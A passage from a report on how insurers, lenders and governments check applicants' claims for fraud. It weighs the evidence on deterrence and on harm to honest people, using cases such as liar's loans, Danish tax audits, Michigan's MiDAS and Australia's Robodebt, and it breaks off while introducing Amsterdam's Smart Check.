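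An American field test shows the problem more directly because the researchers could check who had lied. Arrestees in an Oklahoma jail answered questions about their recent drug use and then took urine tests (Damphousse, 2008, *Voice Stress Analysis*). Two voice-analysis programs caught about 15% of the lies and wrongly flagged about 8.5% of the truthful answers. If 8% of claims were fraudulent, a flag with these error rates would raise the chance that a claim is false from 8% to about 13%. That is below the 22% at which an audit paid for itself at the European insurer studied by Dionne and colleagues.

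Insurance Age's *Allianz uncovers £93m in fraud in first half of 2025* reports that Allianz uses voice analytics to detect fraud and to speed up genuine claims. The term can refer to measuring stress in a caller's voice or to recognizing a repeat caller, which has stronger evidence behind it. An insurer buying such a tool should ask which of the two it does and for results on calls where the truth was later established.

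### Whether these checks discourage lying

The same jail study suggests that a useless lie detector can still deter lying. Only about 14% of the arrestees lied about their drug use when they knew that interviewers were using voice analysis, compared with about 40% in an earlier survey there. The researchers didn't assign people to the two groups at random, so other differences may explain part of the gap. The effect would last only as long as people believed in the machine. An insurer that relied on a test it knew to be useless would also be deceiving its customers.

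None of the tests of photo and document checks described here measured deterrence, but surveys hint at where it might come from. In Verisk's consumer survey, 97% expected at least one penalty for someone caught altering a claim photo or document, and 60% expected legal action, but only 21% thought insurers very likely to detect an edit to a real photo. In terms of the audit formula, people already expect a large penalty and a small chance of being caught, so further threats may add little. An Admiral survey is consistent with this, as only 19% said fear of legal consequences would discourage them most from exaggerating a claim.

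If so, checks that claimants can see should deter more than hidden ones. A detector that runs after the upload deters only people who know about it. An app that requires a live photo, or a form stating that the insurer will phone the garage, makes the check obvious before the claimant decides what to report. However, blocking one way of cheating may push people to another, as in Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's example of the applicant who switches from one fake answer to another. Someone who can't alter the photo can still ask the garage for a generous estimate.

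### What insurers gain by pooling claims

Comparing a claim with earlier ones works only if the insurer has access to the earlier claims. Suppose five insurers have equal shares of the market, and someone uses the same photo for two claims, picking an insurer at random each time. If each insurer searches only its own files, one of them will find the match 20% of the time. This rises to 68% if four of the five share their images, and to 100% if all five do. Pooling also reveals earlier claims that a customer leaves out when applying for cover, and garages or phone numbers that recur across companies.

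A shared register also makes the penalty heavier. British insurers can list people they have caught on the Insurance Fraud Register, and Jon Radford of the Insurance Fraud Bureau, quoted by Admiral, says a listing makes it extremely difficult to get insurance. In the earlier example of a driver who could pad a £1,400 loss by £500, the insurer had to audit about 26% of claims to deter her if it would refuse the whole claim. If a listing would cost her another £2,000 in higher premiums, the required rate falls to about 13%. The lower rate deters her only if she knows the register exists, and a wrong entry costs an honest person just as much.

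Many insurers don't yet share suspicious images and documents well. In Verisk's survey, only 27% of the American claims managers called this sharing strong and highly effective, while 34% called it inconsistent. By job title, 43% of managers thought sharing was strong, compared with 21% of vice presidents. Australian insurers are responding jointly to AI-made claims after concluding that their defences had not kept pace, according to Insurance Business' *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together* (2026).

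Pooling files does much less to catch padded claims. A driver who has one genuine accident and adds an old dent to the bill has not reused a photo and is not on any register, so insurers would find nothing against her even if every one in the country shared its files.

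## What happened when checks were added or removed

Tests on old claims and staged photographs can't show how many people would have lied if nobody had been checking. Lenders, governments and insurers have sometimes produced this evidence unintentionally, by dropping a check in a hurry or by adding one in some places before others. These episodes involved real applicants and large sums. However, the people who faced a check often differed in other ways from those who didn't, so each study's reliability depends on how comparable the two groups were.

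### Mortgages on stated income

During the American housing boom of the 2000s, many lenders let borrowers state their income without proving it. The industry nicknamed these low-documentation mortgages "liar's loans". *Liar's Loan?* (Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil, 2014) studied all 721,767 loans that one large mortgage bank made between January 2004 and February 2008. About 70% were low-documentation loans, which the study compared with the fully documented ones.

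Borrowers with low-documentation loans were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to fall behind on their payments than borrowers who had proved their finances and borrowed through the same channel (the bank itself or one of two kinds of broker). Almost none of this gap came from differences the bank could see, such as credit scores.

Among fully documented borrowers, those with higher incomes missed fewer payments, but among low-documentation borrowers with otherwise similar applications, those who stated higher incomes missed more. This is hard to explain unless many of the high stated incomes were false.

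To estimate how much low-documentation borrowers overstated their incomes, the researchers used the documented borrowers to work out what income usually goes with a given credit score, age, sex, ethnicity, neighbourhood and year. They then predicted the incomes of the low-documentation borrowers, leaving out the self-employed, who often have an honest reason for lacking payslips. Stated incomes exceeded the predictions by 28.7% on average and by 20% at the median. A cruder comparison with neighbourhood incomes gave an overstatement of at least 16% to 19%.

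These estimates assume that low-documentation borrowers did not earn more than similar borrowers who proved their income. This is plausible, because someone with a good salary could usually get better terms by documenting it. But the prediction formula explains only about 7% of the differences in income between people, so it can estimate the average exaggeration but cannot identify who exaggerated.

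The evidence that exaggeration caused the missed payments is weaker. Among loans sold by independent brokers, a fairly large exaggeration of one standard deviation went with a 4-point rise in the chance of falling behind. Most of that rise came from the larger loans that the exaggerated figure made possible. But Blackburn and Vermilyea found that the link between overstated income and missed payments in 2008 and 2009 disappeared once they controlled for other factors. Bocian and Ernst, commenting on a draft of the paper by Jiang and colleagues, asked for better controls for local house prices, which fell sharply in some cities just as these loans came due.

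Borrowers also chose which type of loan to apply for. Dropping the check may have tempted honest people to exaggerate or attracted people who were already willing to. A lender thinking of dropping its income check would get both effects, so it doesn't need to separate them.

The result applies well to any automated lender that accepts the income an applicant types in. A scoring model trained on unverified incomes may treat a high stated income as a sign of default risk, and so give lower scores to applicants who really are well paid. The lender can test for this by comparing how stated income relates to default among verified and unverified borrowers. The bank in the study seems not to have noticed the problem in time, since it charged low-documentation borrowers only 0.08 to 0.30 percentage points more in interest. American regulators later required lenders to document income more fully,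 under what Ambrose, Conklin and Yoshida call the Ability to Repay Rule.

### Pandemic loans on the applicant's word

In 2020 governments deliberately dropped checks because businesses needed money within days. The American Paycheck Protection Program lent businesses $793 billion, largely on the basis of their own certifications, and forgave the loans if they spent the money as intended. *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?* (Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan, 2023) looked for signs of false applications, including businesses that were not on any register, several businesses at one home address, implausibly high pay per employee, and job numbers that contradicted what the same business had told another government programme.

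Among lenders working under the same rules, suspicious loans were concentrated at certain online lenders. By 2021, suspicious lending by online lenders was four times its level at the start of the programme, and the government forgave suspicious loans about as often as others. The signs used to identify these loans do not prove fraud, since a family may honestly run two businesses from one house. But such families are unlikely to explain a large difference between lenders with the same rules.

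Automation alone doesn't explain the problem, because it was concentrated at some online lenders and not others. The government guaranteed the loans and paid lenders a fee for making them, so a lender that skipped checks lost nothing. A private lender that keeps its loans has more reason to check, though the mortgage bank sold more than 85% of its loans to other investors. An insurer normally pays false claims with its own money, so the closer parallel in insurance is a broker or agent who earns commission on each policy and never pays a claim.

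Britain's Bounce Back Loan Scheme lent about £47 billion, with a full government guarantee, and let a small business borrow up to £50,000 on its own statement of its turnover. The National Audit Office reported in December 2021 that the government provisionally estimated that 11% of the loans, or £4.9 billion, were fraudulent. Later official estimates were lower. In December 2025, the government's Covid Counter-Fraud Commissioner put the total cost of fraud and error across all British pandemic schemes at £10.9 billion. None of these figures has a comparison group. Ministers had introduced the scheme because an earlier one with ordinary lender checks was too slow, so honest firms got loans faster in return for some of the loss.

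Some checks, however, would have barely slowed lending. Until about a month after the launch, the lenders had no shared way to stop a business from taking loans from several banks. By then they had lent about 60% of the money. An automated insurer or lender could run this kind of check in seconds before paying, so it has less excuse than a government in an emergency for adding it afterwards.

### Approval before payment, or lawsuits afterwards

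Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people, pays for an ambulance to take a patient to dialysis only if the patient has no other safe way to get there. Moist (2026), in *Ambulance Taxis*, describes many rides that did not meet that rule and were in effect taxi rides at public expense. Eliason, League and colleagues (2025), in *Ambulance Taxis*, count 37.5 million of these rides between 2003 and 2017, at a cost of $7.7 billion, or about $205 each. At that rate, a patient who rides both ways to dialysis three times a week would cost about $64,000 a year.

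The government tried two remedies. Prosecutors and civil lawyers sued ambulance companies that Medicare had already paid. Medicare also introduced prior authorization, which requires a company to show that a patient qualifies before it can count on being paid. Each remedy reached different parts of the country at different times, so the researchers could compare places that had it with places that didn't yet.

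Eliason and colleagues found that prior authorization cut spending much more than the lawsuits did. The number of ambulance companies also fell sharply. Patients' health did not change, and the researchers conclude that most of the lost rides had not been medically necessary. This is unusually good evidence for a study of fraud because it bears on harm to honest people as well as money saved. Stable health doesn't rule out lesser harms, such as a frail patient having to find a lift three times a week.

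The lawsuits may have had less effect because they come years after the ride and concern one company at a time, whereas a company that needs approval is checked on every patient. Such a company also has little reason to hope it won't be caught.

Whether this carries over depends on the timing of the loss. Dialysis follows a schedule, so Medicare can ask for papers in advance. An insurer can't review a car accident in advance, but it could approve the garage's estimate, perhaps by software, before repairs start. The ambulance companies were also businesses that billed every week and had much to lose from a refusal. Garages and repairers resemble them more than a driver who claims once in several years does.

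### Audits and arrests in Massachusetts

Tennyson and Salsas-Forn (2002), in *Claims Auditing in Automobile Insurance*, tried to separate detection from deterrence by comparing which Massachusetts car accident injury claims insurers audited with what the audits found. An insurer that only wants to catch false claims should concentrate on the types where audits most often succeed, while one that also wants to deter them should keep auditing some of the others. The researchers concluded that audits served both purposes.

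Their results depend on what counts as a successful audit. Derrig (2002), who worked for the Massachusetts fraud bureau, points out in *Insurance Fraud* that the outcomes were judgments, such as whether the audit "raised doubt" about a claim, and suggests measuring the money saved instead. He also describes an exercise in which four sets of reviewers read the same Massachusetts injury claims. Each set suspected fraud in 5% to 10% of the claims, but no claim was suspected by all four.

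The study also does not cover any change in auditing. It shows that insurers chose audits in a way that would suit deterrence, but it does not measure how many false claims people decided not to make. An automated insurer can use the method to check whether its own referrals are aimed only at detection, but not to measure deterrence.

A later crackdown in Massachusetts came closer to a before-and-after test. After a woman died in a staged crash in the city of Lawrence in 2003, police and the Insurance Fraud Bureau of Massachusetts formed a task force that arrested scores of people. Insurance Journal's *Mass. Fraud Crackdown Lowers Claims Substantially* (2005) reports that the bureau forecast $25 million of savings in Lawrence for 2004, based on claims in the first nine months compared with the same months of 2003. Insurance Journal (2013) reports that the bureau and an insurers' organization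 credited the crackdown with saving the city's drivers $68 million in premiums, and similar efforts in about a dozen other communities with saving $875 million. The bureau also reports that injury claims statewide fell from 70 per 100 accidents at the start of the programme to 38.

These figures come from the organizations that ran or paid for the crackdown, and they compare the same places before and after it. Claims also fell in four neighbouring communities in the first year, perhaps because the arrests deterred people nearby, or because claims were falling across the area for other reasons. Comparing Lawrence with a distant city that had similar fraud but no task force would have helped to show which. The crackdown probably caused part of the fall in Lawrence, since organized rings had been staging crashes there, but arrests remove the people who stage crashes as well as deterring others.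 A company that settles claims by software can't arrest anyone, so its main contribution would be to find the links between claims that lead investigators to a ring.

Few suspected frauds led to a conviction, even with a specialist bureau. Between 1991 and 2000 the bureau received 17,274 referrals, mostly for car and workers' compensation claims. It opened 3,349 cases, averaging two referrals each, and sent 552 of them for prosecution. Derrig estimates that about 368 would end in proven fraud, or roughly one for every 25 suspected cases. Many of the others may have involved fraud that could not be proved. Insurers therefore have to settle nearly all suspicious claims themselves.

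### Random tax audits in Denmark

The strongest evidence about which statements people falsify comes from tax. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) worked with the Danish tax agency on an experiment with more than 40,000 taxpayers. The agency thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them and did not audit the other half.

Employers, banks and others report most Danish income directly to the tax agency. Taxpayers understated this income by only about 0.3%, but left out around 40% of the income that no one else reported. The overall shortfall was a little over 2%, because third parties reported about 95% of all income. The 40% figure is probably too low, since auditors can't easily find cash that left no trace.

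People with self-reported income, many of whom have small businesses, may differ from people who earn only a salary, so the gap between 0.3% and 40% doesn't prove that third-party reports would make any given person honest. But American figures also show more misreporting where there is less withholding or third-party reporting. For 2014 to 2016, the Internal Revenue Service estimated that taxpayers misreported 1% of income subject to both withholding and third-party reports, 6% where there were substantial reports but no withholding, 15% where there were some reports, and 55% where there were few or none.

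Because the audits were random, they also give a clean test of deterrence. The following year, people who had been audited declared more self-reported income than those who hadn't, as did people who received a letter threatening an audit. Neither the audits nor the letters changed the income that third parties reported, presumably because there was almost nothing left to correct.

For an insurer, this suggests ranking its questions by who else knows the answer. Random audits would help most on questions that no record can settle, such as who drives the car most. The Danish result may overstate how well records work for private companies, because a tax agency can compel employers to report, while an insurer often has only an old record or none.

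### Using a record instead of asking

An insurer with third-party data can ask the customer a question and check the answer against the record, or skip the question and use the record. If it asks, the customer may answer falsely, and the insurer must then decide whether the answer was a mistake and what to do about it. If it skips the question, the form is shorter and the customer has nothing to misreport. But any mistake in the record then goes straight into the price, so the customer needs to be able to see and dispute the record.

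Leaving out one question may not stop people from shading their answer to another. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) studied firms in Ecuador after the tax agency told them that their declared revenue was lower than other records showed. The firms raised their declared revenue, matching the agency's figure when it gave one. They also raised their declared costs, which were harder to check, by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue, so the agency collected little extra tax. The firms' tax returns show the switching between fakes that Ebrahimi and Franceschetti describe.

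An insurer could expect something similar if it began to check past claims but still accepted any stated mileage. It can look for this by tracking the unchecked answers after it adds a record to check against. If average stated mileage falls in the month the claims check starts, the insurer has lost part of the gain from the check.

In lending, the records increasingly come from the applicant's own accounts. With her permission, open banking lets the lender read her bank transactions, and a payroll link lets it read her employer's pay records. FinRegLab, an American research group, reported in 2019 that cash-flow data from six lenders generally predicted credit risk about as well as traditional credit scores. That supports using bank data to predict who will repay, but it doesn't measure how many false income claims the links prevented.

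Measuring the effect of linking a bank account would require choosing at random which applicants must do it. When linking is voluntary, the people who agree probably include few who inflated their income, so their loans would perform better even if the link changed nobody's behaviour. Those who refuse may be hiding something, or may just dislike showing a lender every purchase. Upstart's fuller use of bank data, described earlier, is therefore a reasonable step, but it is not yet evidence that linking changes behaviour. Links also work best for people with a single salary. Someone paid partly in cash is in the same position as the Danish taxpayers with self-reported income, and an unusually low bank balance doesn't prove that she lied.

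Commercial insurance has an older version of this check. In workers' compensation, which covers employees' injuries, the premium depends largely on the employer's payroll, so an insurer may start from an estimate and check the actual figures later. *Audits on workers' comp and general liability claims see an 18% uptick* (Intelligent Insurer, 2025) reports that these premium audits can bring American insurers up to 18% more premium. That is the best case, and some of the increase must come from firms that honestly hired more people than they had expected. Insurers don't have to separate these firms from those that deliberately understated their payroll, because either way the employer pays the correct premium.

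### Forms that arrive already filled in

An insurer can show the customer the record and let her correct it, which is a middle option between asking and not asking. Finland did this with tax returns, introducing prefilled forms for some taxpayers between 1995 and 2004. A study found that those who received one were more likely to report the prefilled items and less likely to claim deductions that weren't prefilled, and that many accepted the form unchanged. Nobody audited the two groups, so the study can't show whether people became more honest.

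Fonseca and Grimshaw, in *Do Behavioral Nudges in Prepopulated Tax Forms Affect Compliance?*, tested what happens when the record is wrong. They gave 554 British workers an invented person's finances and asked them to complete that person's tax return online. Participants kept what was left after tax, and the chance of an audit was at most 10%, so lying earned them more on average. The true taxable figure that the researchers could verify was 69,800 units of a play currency, which participants could later exchange for pounds.

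One group had a blank form. For the others, the researchers filled in the income from self-employment. The figure was either correct, too low because it left out one of two sources of income, or too high because it counted a source twice.

| Income field | Average amount declared | Share of the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 58,629 | 84% |
| Correct | 61,936 | 89% |
| Too high | 67,711 | 97% |
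| Too low | 49,456 | 71% |
| Too low, with a box to tick before editing | 44,547 | 64% |
| Too low, with a message always on screen | 52,190 | 75% |
| Too low, with the same message after a low entry | 55,660 | 80% |

When the form was prefilled with the correct figure for an item, 99% of people declared that item correctly, compared with 75% of those with a blank form. But the share who were honest on the whole form rose only from about two-thirds to 73%, which could be chance.

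The figure that was too low led some people to declare too little. Of the 43 people in that group who did so, 15 left the wrong figure alone and were honest everywhere else. The other 28 cheated more actively. Some may have concluded that the tax office knew less than they had feared, since the wrong entry showed them what its records were missing.

The prefilled figure that was too high seems to have produced the most accurate average, but only because some people's overpayment offset other people's cheating. About 40% of the group declared too much, and 28 of these 35 people had left the wrong figure in place. This mistake cost each of the 28 around £5, from average earnings of about £30. An insurer that judged a prefilled form by its total premium would count this result as a success.

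The message said that most people in the same circumstances entered more than 40,000, and that lower figures were more likely to lead to an audit. It raised the declared amount significantly only when it appeared in response to a low entry. Even then, it reduced how much people cheated more clearly than how many people cheated. It also slowed honest people down by about 45 seconds. Requiring people to tick a box before correcting the figure made matters worse, because it made correction harder for those who wanted to tell the truth.

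This applies directly to insurance forms, though the participants were handling someone else's finances for small sums. Suppose an insurer fills in 6,000 miles from an old inspection record, and the customer now drives 9,000. If she leaves the figure alone, it is hard to say whether she lied, and unfair to refuse her claim later because of it. An insurer should prefill only what it knows reliably, make corrections easy, and ask an open question where its record is old. Software that drafts a claim from a customer's photos raises the same problem, because some honest people will sign a draft that overstates the damage.

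### Tougher laws

American states passed 124 laws against insurance fraud between 1988 and 1999. Hoyt, Mustard and Powell (2004), in *The Effectiveness of State Legislation in Mitigating Moral Hazard*, compared states using the different dates of these laws. Since nobody can observe fraud directly, they used the ratio of what car insurers paid for injuries to what they paid for property damage as a proxy. Whiplash is easy to fake and hard to disprove, so more fraud should push the ratio up.

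The researchers compared how fast the ratio was changing before and after each law. It fell relative to its earlier trend after three kinds of law: those that required insurers to investigate fraud (usually through a special investigation unit), those that made fraud a felony, and those that had prosecutors report convicted professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, to their licensing bodies. In states that required investigation, the ratio had been rising by 0.048 a year before the law and fell by 0.074 a year afterwards.

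Laws that required a printed warning on forms or created a state fraud bureau had no significant effect. Laws that required insurers to report suspected fraud to the authorities seemed to make matters worse, perhaps because insurers then left the work to the state. The finding on warnings fits the mixed results of the randomized trials. The standard warning said that fraud was a crime, which most people presumably already knew.

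The researchers only partly deal with a weakness in their method. States may pass laws when fraud has just jumped, and a sudden jump often fades by itself. In Connecticut the ratio rose 48% from 1988 to 1991, the state created a fraud bureau in 1992, and the ratio then fell 45%. Across the country the ratio also rose 27% up to 1992 and then fell by more than a third. Once the researchers allowed for national trends, fraud bureaus had no detectable effect. A jump confined to one state would still make a law look effective in their analysis. The ratio also responds to changes unrelated to fraud, such as the cost of treating a sprain.

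Even with those doubts, the investigation result is the most useful for an automated insurer, because it concerns the insurer's own work and not a court's. An insurer that replaces claims staff with software and lets its investigation unit shrink would reverse the change that was associated with lower fraud. The licensing result rests on only seven states, but the licensing measure, like the one in the ambulance study, acted on professionals who take part in many claims and need permission to keep working.

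### Losing the whole claim

In Britain, a policyholder who exaggerates a claim forfeits all of it, including the genuine part. Judges have defended this as a deterrent. Richards, in *The Forfeiture Rule and Deterrence*, describes the case of Galloway, who added a false £2,000 claim for a computer to a genuine burglary loss of about £16,000 and received nothing.

Richards argues that no one has shown that the rule deters fraud. Research on crime generally finds that the likelihood of being caught matters more than the severity of the punishment, and that neither has much effect if people think the other is negligible. People also judge their chances of being caught from stories they remember, and give less weight to future penalties. In a 2010 ABI survey, 51% thought insurance fraud was unlikely or very unlikely to be detected. This evidence is a good reason to doubt that the rule deters,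 but it doesn't measure the rule's effect. One of the alternatives Richards suggested, moving the honesty declaration to the top of the form, relied on the signature study that the journal later retracted.

Under the audit formula, an addition like Galloway's is unprofitable on average if the chance of exposure is above about 11%. The rule mainly threatens people who add a little to a large real loss. Someone who invents the whole loss has no genuine part to forfeit and so loses nothing under the rule. Criminal law and fraud registers have to deal with those cases.

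The Supreme Court created an exception in the 2016 *Versloot* case, holding that a claimant does not forfeit a valid claim by telling a lie that turns out to be irrelevant to it. Someone who really owned and lost a watch, but forged a replacement for its missing receipt, may fall under this exception. An automated British insurer therefore must not reject a claim solely because a document is forged. It still has to find out whether the loss happened, which is what its software is worst at determining.

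Some insurers may discourage exaggeration by underpaying claims. *Insurance Fraud and Optimal Claims Settlement Strategies* (Crocker and Tennyson, 2002) analyses losses that claimants can disguise so well that an audit would not help. In this analysis, the insurer's best response is to make padding less rewarding by paying only part of each extra pound claimed, without underpaying so much that claimants sue. For example, it might pay 90p of each extra pound claimed for neck pain, which is easy to exaggerate, and the full pound for a broken leg.

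An insurer can apply such a discount without proving that any claimant exaggerated, and software can apply it consistently to thousands of claims. But it also takes 10% from claimants who reported their pain accurately, so they receive less than they were owed, while those who padded their claims by about a tenth receive roughly the right amount.

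## What checks cost honest applicants

An insurer that pays 90p in the pound for neck pain takes a known 10p in the pound from every honest claimant. But most checks burden honest people in ways that never appear in the accounts, such as an afternoon spent looking for a receipt, a month's wait for a roof repair or a claim they gave up halfway. The best measurements of these burdens come from public benefits, because agencies record who dropped out, who came back and how much they lost.

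### Eligible people who drop out

Americans who receive food benefits under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) have to show regularly that they still qualify. They fill in a form, send in payslips and speak to a caseworker. Anyone who misses the interview loses the benefit, even though the interview doesn't decide whether they qualify. In San Francisco, more than half of the cases failed this process. Most may have become ineligible, or many eligible people may never have finished.

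Homonoff and Somerville (2021), in *Program Recertification Costs*, used a city's interview schedule to test whether recertification also removes eligible people. The city rotated first interview dates through the month, so a person's date was unrelated to their income, but everyone had to finish by the last day of the month. Someone who missed an early interview had about four weeks to rebook, while someone who missed a late one had only a few days. If the process removed only ineligible people, the date would make no difference.

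Among roughly 40,000 cases, those with interviews at the end of the month were 10 percentage points less likely to stay on the programme than those with interviews at the start. This was a fall of 22%, so the share who stayed on must have dropped from about 45% to 35%. For every 1,000 people with a late interview, about 100 lost their benefits because of the date. About 75 of them were back within weeks, so the agency must have found them eligible. The other 25 stayed off for at least a year. The average loss was $550, but someone who stayed off for a full year could lose about $2,000.

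Most of these people seem to have forgotten the interview or never known about it. People missed their first interview equally often whatever its date, but those with late dates ran out of time to reschedule. Voicemails and text messages after a missed interview partly made up for this. Homonoff suggested to the American Economic Association two other cheap fixes: a grace period before benefits stop, and a deadline thirty days after each person's interview date.

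The people who dropped out were as needy as the average recipient, judging by the size of their benefits. Digital Government Hub's *SNAP Experiences Summary* (2025) reports that younger adults, people with jobs and households with children are more likely to lose benefits and re-enrol, and that many older people also struggle with the process. Handling a case that closes and reopens can cost the agency twice as much as handling one that stays open.

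Nichols and Zeckhauser argued in 1982 that a tiresome application can improve a programme by putting off people who don't really need the money. Homonoff and Somerville cite studies that support this idea and others that contradict it. An insurer's demand for receipts may not put off people who invent losses in the same way, because a practised fraudster has a receipt ready and an honest claimant may have thrown hers away years ago.

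When a check discourages honest applicants, the drop in claims can also look like deterrence of fraud. Suppose an insurer starts to demand receipts for stolen goods, and theft claims fall from 1,000 a month to 900. The missing 100 may be people who decided not to lie or honest people who could not find their receipts. The insurer saves the same amount either way, so it has less reason to find out than a public agency, which fails at its job when it loses eligible people.

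Insurers and lenders publish very little about who abandons an application or claim. A lender running the randomized test of bank-account links suggested earlier could also compare completion rates between the groups, counting only applicants whose income it can confirm from another source. An insurer could phone a random sample of people who abandoned claims, offer to help them finish, and see how many of the claims were valid.

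### Identity checks that reject the right person

Many online applications now begin with an identity check, in which the applicant photographs an identity document and takes a selfie. Software tests whether the document looks genuine, whether the two faces match and whether a live person took the selfie. The US General Services Administration recruited people to try five commercial products on their own phones. Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, analysed the results for the 3,991 people who completed all five.

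| Product | Genuine people rejected | Range allowed for each group | Groups outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0% to 15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4% to 22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7% to 19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander people (rejected less often) |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3% to 21.3% | Black people, and people with the darkest skin tones (rejected more often) |
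| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9% to 61.3% | None |

The range is the average rejection rate plus or minus a margin for chance. The researchers redrew the sample 1,000 times, noted the largest random deviation for any group each time, and set the margin so that few of those deviations exceeded it. This reduces false alarms, but it may make some products look fairer than they are. Badger could have rejected 22% of one group, against an average of 14%, and still passed. Three other products came close to their upper limits for people with the darkest skin tones, a group of only 576. Hedgehog passed even though it rejected more than half of the people tested.

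The true rejection rates may be higher, because the researchers left out people who gave up partway. The study also doesn't report how well the products caught impostors, so a low rejection rate might come from a lax check. GSA's *Equity Study reaches 4000 participants* listed other questions to examine later, including which step fails most often and whether people with newer or more expensive phones do better.

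A rejection is therefore very weak evidence of fraud. If 2% of applicants were impostors and the best product caught 90% of them, it would reject 18 impostors and 103 genuine people in every 1,000 applicants. An insurer that added each rejection to its fraud score would mostly penalize people for bad lighting, old phones and worn documents. It should instead offer another route, such as a second attempt with help or a check against a licensing record. Fatima and colleagues expect this would improve the results.

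### Fraud findings without a person in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a computer system called MiDAS to decide fraud cases. By August 2015, the system had made 62,784 fraud findings against 49,910 people. The agency later reviewed all the findings and reversed about 53,400 of them (85%), according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017).

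Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) gives an earlier and better-known error rate of 93%, which it attributes to the state's first review. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*, that rate applies to findings that no human had reviewed, which would explain why it is higher.

A federal appeals court described the process in a related case in 2019. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with their employers'. Employers reported pay by the quarter, and the system could spread it evenly over the weeks, so someone who worked for one month and claimed for the next two could appear to have hidden earnings. The system then sent the claimant a short questionnaire, often through an online account they had stopped using. If the claimant didn't give a satisfactory answer within ten days, the system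 recorded fraud and added a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. It also looked back six years, so some people were questioned about claims from 2007.

MiDAS's flags might have done little harm if they had only led to investigations. Only 15% of its findings were upheld, compared with an expected hit rate of 57.8% for the European insurer's score, but investigators could have cleared most of the other 85% before the state took any money. Michigan instead treated each flag as a finding of fraud. The state later acknowledged that nobody had checked the computer's conclusions and that it had imposed the fines automatically, according to Bridge Michigan (2024). The plaintiffs in a class action alleged that the state took money from people's pay and tax refunds without due process, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations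 of Unemployment Fraud* (2022).

The remedies came slowly. A 2017 settlement required the agency to notify people of an accusation and give them time to respond, and the agency began to refund $20.8 million. A separate lawsuit filed in 2015 ended with a $20 million settlement that a judge approved in January 2024. About 3,000 people share that money (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*), an average of roughly $6,700 each before legal fees. Some people whom the state had wrongly accused could not claim, because eligibility depended on when the state first took their money (Michigan Public, 2022).

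### Averaged incomes in Australia

Australia made a similar mistake on a larger scale. From 2016, a scheme later known as Robodebt compared the earnings welfare recipients reported with their tax records. Welfare payments depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records usually gave a total for a longer period, so the scheme divided that total evenly across the fortnights.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, and honestly claims benefits while she has no work in the other half. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Applying that average to the 13 fortnights when she was on benefits makes it look as if she hid A$1,000 in each. The agency asked people to correct such figures with payslips, sometimes years old, and treated the average as true if they did not.

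The government raised at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million, according to the Federal Court judge who approved the first settlement in 2021. It had conceded in a test case in late 2019 that averaging alone could not prove a debt. It then repaid the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The royal commission into the scheme, which reported in 2023, heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

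Individual appeals did not stop the scheme. A tribunal found the method unlawful as early as 2017, but the government neither challenged its decisions in court nor changed the scheme. An insurer could do the same by settling each complaint about a faulty red flag while leaving the flag in place. A lender could repeat the averaging error by dividing annual income by twelve and wrongly concluding that a fruit picker who truthfully reported her August pay had overstated her income.

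### The case against State Farm

No insurer has admitted to an error like these, but one American lawsuit concerns whether fraud screening treats honest customers unequally. Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, sued State Farm under the federal Fair Housing Act in December 2022, and Riian Wynn, another Black homeowner in the state, joined in March 2023. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company uses algorithms to separate claims that may be fraudulent or complex from simple ones, and that these algorithms can pick up race from correlated facts such as postal code, so that Black customers' claims get more scrutiny.

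Wynn and her white next-door neighbour were both insured by State Farm when the same storm blew the roof membrane off both homes. Wynn says her claim took about three months longer, that the company asked her for documents and inspections it did not ask of her neighbour, and that she dealt with its staff at least 50 times.

The statistical evidence is a 2021 survey by the polling company YouGov of 648 white and 151 Black State Farm customers in six Midwestern states. State Farm had asked 64% of the Black customers and 46% of the white customers for extra paperwork. It had paid 30% of the Black customers and 39% of the white customers within a month. The paperwork gap is much too large to be chance, although with so few Black respondents the true gap could be anywhere from about 9 to 27 points, and the payment gap is less certain.

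The survey can't show what caused either gap. The two groups may have had different kinds of damage, bigger or smaller claims, or different local adjusters. To show that a fraud score was responsible, someone would have to compare similar claims with different scores, and only the insurer has that data. The survey covered all claims, while a test of unfair burden should compare honest ones.

The court dismissed parts of the case in September 2023 and let one claim under the Act continue. Bloomberg Government's *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms* (2023) reports that the judge found a plausible link between State Farm's policy and the racial gaps. In February 2024, another judge wrote that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether the alleged tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". He told the parties to identify the tools first.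 According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, the two sides were still exchanging evidence in February 2026 and the court had ordered no remedy. State Farm denies the allegations, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI's Racial Bias Claims Tested in Court as US Regulations Lag* (2025).

More than a year after the suit began, nobody in court could explain how the company sorted its claims. An insurer that logs each score, the facts behind it and the steps that followed could explain this quickly. It could also find such a gap itself, before its customers hired a polling company to look for one.

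### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair score

The city of Amsterdam set out to build a fair system for choosing which new welfare applications its staff should investigate, a choice previously left to caseworkers' judgement. It spent about €500,000 on the model, called Smart Check, and consulted outside experts. It left nationality and similar facts out of the model and chose a type whose scoring staff could inspect. MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published an investigation of the project in 2025.

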